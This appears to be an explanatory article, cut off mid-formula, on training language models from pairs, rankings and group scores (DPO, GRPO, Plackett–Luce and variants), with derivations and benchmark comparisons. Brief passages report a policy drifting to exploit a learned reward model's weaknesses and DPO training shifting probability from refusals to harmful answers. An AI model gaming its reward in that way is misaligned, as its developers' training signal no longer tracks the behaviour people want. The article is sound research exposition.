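# Pairs, rankings and group scores as training objectives for language models

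## How a language model learns from comparisons between its answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, and then usually fine-tune it on good answers written by people or stronger models. Many developers then train it further by comparing its answers. The model gives several answers to the same prompt, a person or a program judges them, and training makes the model more likely to give the better answers and less likely to give the worse ones.

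The judgement can take different forms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Losses derived from the Plackett–Luce model, a probability model of rankings, use an ordering of several answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses a score for each answer, which it compares with the group's average score. All of these methods use the same few pieces of mathematics.

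### The probability of an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words or fragments such as "learn" and "-ing". At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for Meta's Llama 3 holds about 128,000 of them. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it, is the product of these next-token probabilities:

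π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities. If an answer has 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its probability is about 10⁻²³. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and gives a more manageable −52.7 for the 500-token answer. They also use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for the model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers.

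Training changes the model's parameters θ, the billions of numbers that determine all these probabilities. The gradient of log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the log-probability of y fastest. Moving θ a small step along the gradient makes y more likely, and moving it the opposite way makes y less likely.

The network computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. According to the derivative in *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), a training step towards a target token with probability p raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The upward push is proportional to 0.8 for a target with probability 0.2 and to 0.01 for one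 with probability 0.99, so the effect fades as the target becomes likely.

Training a model to make one answer less likely can also lower the probability of answers that were not rejected. Suppose three possible one-token answers have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and we take one gradient step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of the third. The logits change by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9, and the new probabilities are roughly 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second answer loses more than a quarter of its probability, and the first gains all the probability that the other two lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets worse the less likely the rejected answer already was. It matters for any objective that lowers the probability of some answers, including DPO and GRPO.

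### One form for every update

Most of the objectives differ less in what they do to the parameters than their formulas suggest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, writes the update of each method as a sum over answers:

update = Σᵢ cᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

A training step makes answer i more likely if its coefficient cᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the coefficient's size sets how strongly. The version in *DeepSeekMath* works token by token and averages over the length of the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on written answers gives every answer a coefficient of 1. Rejection sampling keeps only a model's correct answers, so it gives those a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. DPO gives the two answers in a pair coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Apart from a small correction that keeps the model near its starting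 point, GRPO gives positive coefficients to answers that scored above the group's average and negative ones to those below.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, later fitted eight methods into much the same scheme, adding a factor for answers that come from an older copy of the model and a mask that switches off unstable steps. The shared form is useful because two methods that put the same coefficients on the same answers take the same step, even if their derivations differ. Objectives can therefore be compared by which answers enter the sum and what coefficients they get.

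### Pairs, rankings and scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example of a pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model's output is "Jacob Zuma"; another's is Cyril Ramaphosa's name, with advice to check a recent source. The user prefers the second answer, and the training record holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. "Preferred" means only better than the alternative. Lambert points out in a textbook with the same title that both answers in a pair may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

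A ranking puts several answers in order. A score gives each answer a number, which may be a person's rating from 1 to 5, the output of a reward model (a network that developers train to predict human judgements) or the result of an automatic check. Developers can turn scores into a ranking and a ranking into pairs, but they can't reverse either step.

*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives a good example of the information lost when scores are turned into rankings or pairs. Four samples, A to D, score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, so A is excellent and the other three are about equally poor. Ranking them keeps the order but loses how far A is ahead of B, so the step from C to D looks as large as the step from A to B. The ranking can also be split into six pairs, but a loss that ignores margins then treats "C beats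 D" like "A beats D". Keeping only one pair, A over D, leaves out B and C.

The same paper trained an image generator with DPO on pairs chosen in different ways from four samples. Pairs with the widest score gap gave the fastest progress and the best final result, pairs with the narrowest gap gave slow progress, and using all six pairs gave results in between. This is some evidence that margins matter, but choosing the widest pair already uses the scores, so part of a pairwise method's success may come from scores that its loss doesn't include.

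When a check returns only right or wrong, a pair of answers doesn't show how hard the prompt was, though there are no finer margins to lose. Suppose three of eight answers to a prompt are correct. One correct answer and one wrong answer make a valid pair, but a prompt where seven of eight answers were correct could produce the same kind of pair.

Researchers sometimes deliberately discard information about how strong a preference is. Lambert describes early work that collected judgements on an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then reduced them to a binary choice before training the reward model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that ratings can be poor measurements, because a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than a 5 out of 5. But they object to using order alone, since it omits the size of each improvement.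 In their example, one model wins on two prompts out of three through small improvements, while the other wins on the third by fixing a dangerous medical error. Counting wins picks the first model, although the second is the better choice. They prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model, because the comparisons do not show how much one prompt matters relative to another.

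### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from pairs, a training method needs a link between who wins and how good the answers are. The usual link is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should beat B in about 73 of 100 comparisons. If a third answer, C, has a reward of 0, B beats C at the same rate, and A beats C with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Because each answer has a single reward, the model cannot represent a judge who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

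Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from the theory of choice. In this theory, a judge perceives each answer's reward plus random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. The probability of picking a given answer is exactly the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards if the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail.

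Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the observed choices probable, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the data. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Rewards of 102 and 101 would fit just as well as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, shows that this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same constant to every answer's reward on a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

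Whitfill and Slocum raise a more serious problem. The model estimates the size of an improvement from how reliably judges prefer it. Nearly everyone prefers an answer with an obvious spelling mistake corrected, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements get about the same reward difference, although the second matters far more. Most datasets also hold only one comparison for each pair of answers, which isn't enough to distinguish a 73 per cent preference from a 99 per cent one. A reward model can pool evidence from similar prompts to better estimate how often judges would prefer an answer, but this does little to show how much the improvement matters.

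### Reward minus drift

A policy that simply maximised a learned reward would go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on the sort of answers it has met. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift away and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Rafailov and colleagues add that it may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The standard goal therefore has a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

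The average E runs over prompts and over answers from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. In this order, it is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

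The policy that achieves the maximum multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two answers each have probability 0.5 under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0, then β = 1 raises the better answer's probability to 0.73. The average reward is then 0.73, the penalty 0.11 and the objective 0.62, compared with an objective of 0.50 for keeping the reference policy and 0.31 for always giving the better answer. With β = 10 the better answer's probability is only 0.52, and with β = 0.1 it is more than 0.9999.

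Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, because the rescaling runs over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000¹⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Training therefore has to approach the optimum through gradient steps on a few sampled answers.

### Where the answers come from

In offline training, developers collect the answers once, before training starts, and the model learns from that fixed set. In online training, the current model produces new answers at every step. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places both on one scale, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Training is online if that model is refreshed after every update and offline if it is never refreshed. The paper's semi-online runs refreshed it every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

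*DeepSeekMath* shows that the source of the training answers can affect the results. It compares two runs that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers only, with the same coefficients. The offline run used answers from the starting model, and the online run used answers from the current one. The results were close early on, when the models generating the answers barely differed, but the online run did clearly better later. DPO in its original form is offline and GRPO is online, so comparing them directly changes both the objective and the source of the answers.

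### Verifiable rewards and pass@k

A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used a program that compares the final answer with a known result and accepts 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and inspect its output.

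If all the answers to a prompt pass the check, or all fail, the check gives no basis for comparing them. There is no pair of right and wrong answers, and every score equals the group's average. This is common on easy prompts. A model that answers a prompt correctly nine times in ten will get eight out of eight right about 43 per cent of the time.

Researchers often report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing for each problem

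pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 comes to 0.78. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67, and on average it comes out too low. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8 per cent of their 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2 per cent with 100.

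A training method can look better or worse depending on the choice of k. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote among the model's answers but left pass@k unchanged. It concludes that training made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already sometimes solve, but did not improve its fundamental abilities.

### The disagreement

Advocates of pairs argue that one preferred answer and one rejected answer are enough, because a loss on pairs can lead to the same best policy as the full reward objective. Advocates of rankings argue that an ordering of several answers provides more information, since it places each answer relative to all the others. Advocates of group scores argue that scores provide the most information, because only scores show how far apart the answers are.

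## The case for training on pairs of answers

Raters find it hard to score answers consistently one at a time. A rater may give an answer 3 out of 5 in the morning and a similar one 4 in the afternoon, and two raters may use the same scale differently. A rater who sees two answers side by side only has to pick the better one. Supporters of pairwise training argue that comparisons are therefore more dependable than scores, and that a training method should use them directly. Rafailov and colleagues add that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that strong models, rather than people, now supply most of the preference labels for DPO.

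The other argument is that DPO is simpler and needs less compute and memory. The standard method before DPO, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on the comparisons and then trains the policy against it, generating new answers throughout. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the generation. Its loss takes a few lines of code, and developers can compute the frozen reference policy's log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert says storing them cuts peak memory by about half.

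DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models. According to Lambert, researchers did not find data and settings that worked until that autumn, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made the method popular. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used it in 2025. Lambert now thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, since most laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

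### From the reward objective to a loss on pairs

The claim that pairs are enough rests on a short derivation. It starts from the objective of reward minus drift. For one prompt x, with the KL divergence written out, the goal is to

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Because r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the bracket is the logarithm of π divided by π_ref × e^(r/β). That denominator looks like a probability distribution over answers, but its values don't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total fixes this:

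Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

q(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy π* is therefore q.

Z(x) is the total that nobody can compute for a real model, and Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the formula for the reward:

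r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The earlier example had two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and at β = 1 the best policy gave them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The first term on the right is then 0.38 for the better answer and −0.62 for the worse one. Adding β log Z(x), which is 0.62 for both answers, gives the original rewards of 1 and 0. The difference between the rewards is 1 with or without the 0.62, because it is added to both.

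The Bradley–Terry model uses only that difference. Both answers belong to the same prompt and share the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the probability that the preferred answer y_w beats the rejected answer y_l, in terms of policies alone. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and makes the observed choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

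The term β log(π / π_ref) is the answer's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality. For any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

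### What one update does

Let m be the margin, the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. A step down the gradient of the loss is

update = β × σ(−m) × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x))

The weight σ(−m) depends on how well the policy already separates the two answers.

| Margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Coefficients at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | ±0.098 |
| −2 | 0.88 | ±0.088 |
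| 0 | 0.50 | ±0.050 |
| 2 | 0.12 | ±0.012 |
| 4 | 0.02 | ±0.002 |

Every pair starts at a margin of 0, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. If updates on other pairs push a pair into the wrong order, its weight rises towards 1. Once the margin reaches 4, the pair has almost no further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

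β also limits drift through the weight. A margin of 4 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 40 at β = 0.1 but by 400 at β = 0.01, so training keeps pushing them apart for much longer at the smaller β.

The half of the update that makes the preferred answer more likely and the half that makes the rejected one less likely can affect other prompts quite differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with DPO. At checkpoints during training, they measured whether each half moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end. On held-out prompts of the same kind as the training data, the raising half accounted for most of the movement towards those answers. On helpfulness prompts from another dataset, the raising half moved the model towards its final answers early in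 training while the lowering half moved it away, and later these effects reversed. This is some evidence that rejected answers help a model apply preferences to new kinds of prompt. But the measurement shows only agreement with the final model, which is not necessarily better.

### IPO, SimPO and ORPO

DPO's loss always falls a little further when the margin grows, so even a pair that every judge orders the same way keeps pulling the policy away from the reference. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a finite target instead. With g for the difference between the two log-ratios, before any multiplication by β,

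IPO loss = (g − 1/(2β))²

When β = 0.1, the target for g is 5. The update shrinks as g approaches 5 and reverses if g exceeds it. Lambert says the purpose is to limit overfitting.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference policy and averages the log-probability over the number of tokens |y|:

SimPO loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

The implicit reward in DPO measures how much an answer's log-probability has changed from the reference model, so a preferred answer can have the higher reward while the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. SimPO bases the reward on the answer's average log-probability per token, which is closer to what determines the model's output. Averaging keeps length from dominating. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 20 tokens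 and a log-probability of −30. The rejected answer has the higher total, but the preferred answer has the higher average, at −0.8 compared with −1.5. The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward has to exceed the rejected answer's.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, later gave a derivation for SimPO. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. The same steps as for DPO then give a loss with no reference policy. The averaging and the margin, which they call practical modifications, don't follow from the derivation. They also trained Pythia models to summarise, using the entropy objective on fresh samples. These models often over-optimised the learned reward, while runs with a KL penalty stayed stable. They guess that SimPO's fixed dataset and margin partly replace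 the reference policy. If so, SimPO's offline success doesn't show that a reference policy is unnecessary in general.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also works without a reference policy, and merges preference training with ordinary fine-tuning:

ORPO loss = −log π(y_w | x) − λ log σ(log(odds(y_w) / odds(y_l))), where odds(y) = π(y | x) / (1 − π(y | x))

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer, and λ sets the strength of the comparison. For a whole answer with a probability of 10⁻²³, the odds and the probability are practically the same. ORPO uses the average probability per token, where the two differ substantially. A probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9, and 0.8 gives odds of 4.

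### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

All these comparisons depend on a difference, which can grow even when both of its parts fall. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −50, and training lowers the preferred one to −55 and the rejected one to −75. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, yet the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before.

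Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It can be harmless if the probability goes to answers that are just as good. To see where it goes, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

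Their explanation comes from how the network computes logits. It represents the prompt and each token in the vocabulary as vectors, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the prompt's. A DPO step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the preferred token "No" is (−2, 0), the rejected token "Never" is (−3, 1), and "Yes" is (2, 0). A step of (1, −1) then changes the logit of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. This happens because subtracting the vector for "Never" from the similar vector for "No" removes most of what they share.

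For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure the overlap with a score computed from the model's internal vectors for the two answers. This score identified the training pairs that contributed most to displacement. Similar answers are common in practice, which *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes to the way developers generate preference datasets. The paper also reports that the likelihoods of preferred and rejected test answers both dropped sharply after DPO.

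The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

A different account starts from the KL penalty. Each answer contributes π × log(π / π_ref) to the KL divergence, and that term is negative if the answer has become less likely. The sum over all answers can't be negative, but the sum over just the two answers in a pair can. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO's loss is equally consistent with a weaker penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. An answer's contribution to this penalty is lowest when its probability is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability. If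 some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every best policy under the weaker penalty gives the dataset's answers, including the preferred ones, at most that share of their reference probability.

Pipano and colleagues' remedy, SquaredPO, uses a different penalty that is lowest at the reference probability. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with β divided by π / π_ref separately for each answer. If the preferred answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which counteracts the fall. On a summarisation task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report less displacement than with DPO and competitive quality.

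One simpler remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tests this with length-normalised DPO, and the preferred answers' reward stayed within 0.08 of zero while the rejected answers' reward fell to −14.2. The model still lost ability on tasks outside its training target, so keeping the preferred answers' reward steady does not prevent every side effect. Another simple remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too alike. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that this worked better than the added term. I would give that comparison the most weight because it tests the harm itself and not just the log-probabilities.

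### Eight losses under one protocol

Many variants have their own favourable results, but the differences between them may come from tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested eight losses with the same procedure in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. All eight use the same data, a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, because their losses depend on the difference between the two scores. The paper classifies APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT as pointwise, because they push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. ASFT, for instance, amounts to classifying each answer as good or bad. The losses also use different scores. ORPO and ASFT use an odds score, while the others use a log-probability, usually relative to a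 reference policy.

ORPO and ASFT originally combined fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and had no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two stages and added a β to each method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the separate fine-tuning stage raised ORPO's score from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent and ASFT's from 14.5 to 16.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected benchmark where a language model compares answers with a baseline's. Tuning β then added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

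For the main comparison, they fine-tuned each Llama and Mistral model on the UltraChat dataset and then trained it on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They usually tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each loss, and took the best result. They also used an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, and a mathematics task with Qwen 2.5 models and automatic checking. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The figures below are percentages. The mathematics columns average six benchmarks, and ArenaHard is another benchmark judged by a language model.

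| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
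| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2, by 5.1 points on average. Only one of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four gives a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.014. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B and on the larger Qwen model, where the gap was about 1.5 points. On summaries, nearly every method scored above 90 per cent and the type of loss made little difference. Results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on UltraFeedback were mixed. The gap on AlpacaEval 2 was only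 half a point, but two of the four measures still reached the smallest possible p-value in favour of pairs.

Whether a loss used odds or log-probabilities made no consistent difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried two further scores, each in a pairwise and a pointwise version. On the larger Qwen model, the pairwise version did better with both scores. The score from a method called AlphaPO reached 31.6 per cent in pairwise form and 29.2 in pointwise form, and a score based on the other direction of the KL divergence reached 28.4 and 27.5. But 28.4 is below the result for every pointwise loss in the table, so choosing a bad score can hurt performance more than choosing a pointwise loss. Their conclusion that the score is secondary holds for commonly used scores, but not for scores in general.

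Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that pairs help because of prompt bias, the average score a model gives to all the answers to a prompt. Suppose the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one 1, so their order is already right. DPO with β = 1 pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.12 each way, which leaves their average unchanged. A pointwise loss like ASFT's pushes the preferred score up with a force of 0.05 and the rejected one down with a force of 0.73, mostly to lower the average, which doesn't affect the order. On this hypothesis, the model uses capacity to correct averages that it could have used to fix pairs it still gets wrong.

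That would explain why the gaps appear mainly at intermediate difficulty. On an easy task the model has more than enough capacity for both jobs, and on a very hard one it has too little for either loss to do well. A simulation with tiny networks is consistent with this explanation. When half the prompts carried a bonus for both answers, pairwise losses clearly did better in networks with three hidden units, but not in networks with one hidden unit or more than four. Without the bonus, all the losses did equally well.

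The evidence from real models is weaker because difficulty changes along with the model and the task, though the separate mathematics benchmarks help a little. On the school problems of GSM8K, the larger Qwen model did best with the pointwise Cal-DPO, scoring 87.6 per cent against 87.3 with DPO. On the competition problems of MATH500, the pairwise losses all scored 54 to 55 per cent and the pointwise ones 50 to 51. On the much harder AIME 2024, every loss scored around 2 per cent, and the pairwise and pointwise scores overlapped.

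Gorbatovski and colleagues studied only offline training and don't extend the result to fresh samples. They also don't compare pairs with rankings or with scores for a whole group of answers. Their result supports pairwise losses over pointwise ones on the same pairs, which is a narrower claim than advocates of pairwise losses make.

It also shows how much tuning matters. DPO's best β was 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on UltraFeedback and more than 30 times as large, at 0.1, for the smaller Qwen model on mathematics. This sensitivity is relevant to the results in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, for which Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each, and tested them on GSM8K. No variant beat plain DPO by a statistically significant amount, and SimPO scored 11.5 points lower. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored higher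 than DPO, 85.8 per cent to 83.9.

Li attributes the reversal to model size, but used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO throughout. To meet the margin at those settings, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β = 5, which makes a typical token about 150 times as likely. The best γ/β ratios that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for SimPO on Qwen were 0.8 and 0.05. SimPO's poor result at the smaller size may therefore be due more to the settings than to the loss.

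## The case for training on whole rankings

Much of the work of judging an answer goes into reading the prompt. A rater who has read a long forum post and two summaries of it can place a third summary with little extra effort. Ranking K answers settles K(K−1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 28 for eight. These comparisons overlap, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, so ranking them gives about as much information as 15 separate yes-or-no judgements, compared with one for a single pair.

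Developers often collect a ranking and then break it up. Tang and Feng (2025) write in *Beyond Pairwise* that OpenAI split its rankings into all possible pairs when it trained InstructGPT, and that many academic studies score several answers with a reward model but keep only the best and the worst. Advocates of rankings want one loss on the whole list, which can also weight a mistake by its place in the list. A chatbot's user normally sees one answer, so confusing the best answer with the worst matters more than confusing the sixth with the seventh.

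### A ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices from a shrinking pool. The judge picks the best answer, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and goes on until one answer is left. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is its share of the pool's total e^r. For answers y₁ to y_K, in order from best to worst,

P(ranking) = ∏ₖ e^r(yₖ) / (e^r(yₖ) + e^r(yₖ₊₁) + … + e^r(y_K)), for k from 1 to K − 1

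With two answers there is only one choice, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

The earlier answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so their values of e^r are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The judge picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67, and then picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a likelihood of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The reverse ranking has a likelihood of 0.02, and the other four orders account for the rest.

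Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's substitution works here too. Z(x) cancels from every fraction, as it does for pairs. With s for an answer's implicit reward, this leaves

Plackett–Luce loss = −Σₖ log(e^sₖ / (e^sₖ + e^sₖ₊₁ + … + e^s_K))

Each choice in the series raises the probability of the answer picked and lowers those of the others in the pool, in proportion to their shares. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the shares are equal. With three answers ranked A, B, C, the first choice gives them coefficients of +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, times β, and the second adds +1/2 for B and −1/2 for C. The totals are +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83. DPO on all three pairs would give +1, 0 and −1, so the main difference at this point is a small upward push on B.

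### Other losses on the same list

The obvious alternative is to fit all the pairs by summing −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) over every pair where answer i ranks above answer j. This treats the comparisons as independent, so the three pairs in the example have a joint probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.47, close to the 0.49 above. But it also assigns a total probability of 0.13 to circular outcomes, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue that fitting pairs is statistically less efficient for this reason.

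ListNet, a loss from research on search engines, uses the labels' values as well as their order. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, apply it to implicit rewards. The softmax of the labels gives a target share tᵢ for each answer, and training matches the softmax of the implicit rewards to it:

ListNet loss = −Σᵢ tᵢ log(e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ)

A softmax turns labels of 2, 1 and 0 into targets of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is lowest when the gaps between the implicit rewards equal the gaps between the labels, whereas the Plackett–Luce loss keeps falling as the reward gaps widen. When most labels are zero, Ren and colleagues divide each label by the sum of the labels instead of taking a softmax.

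A third alternative keeps the pairs but weights them. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, at Google and Google DeepMind, treat the prompt as a search query and the answers as documents to put in order. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, borrows its weights from a search-ranking method called LambdaRank:

LiPO-λ loss = Σ Δᵢⱼ × log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), over pairs with ψᵢ > ψⱼ

Δᵢⱼ = |2^ψᵢ − 2^ψⱼ| × |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

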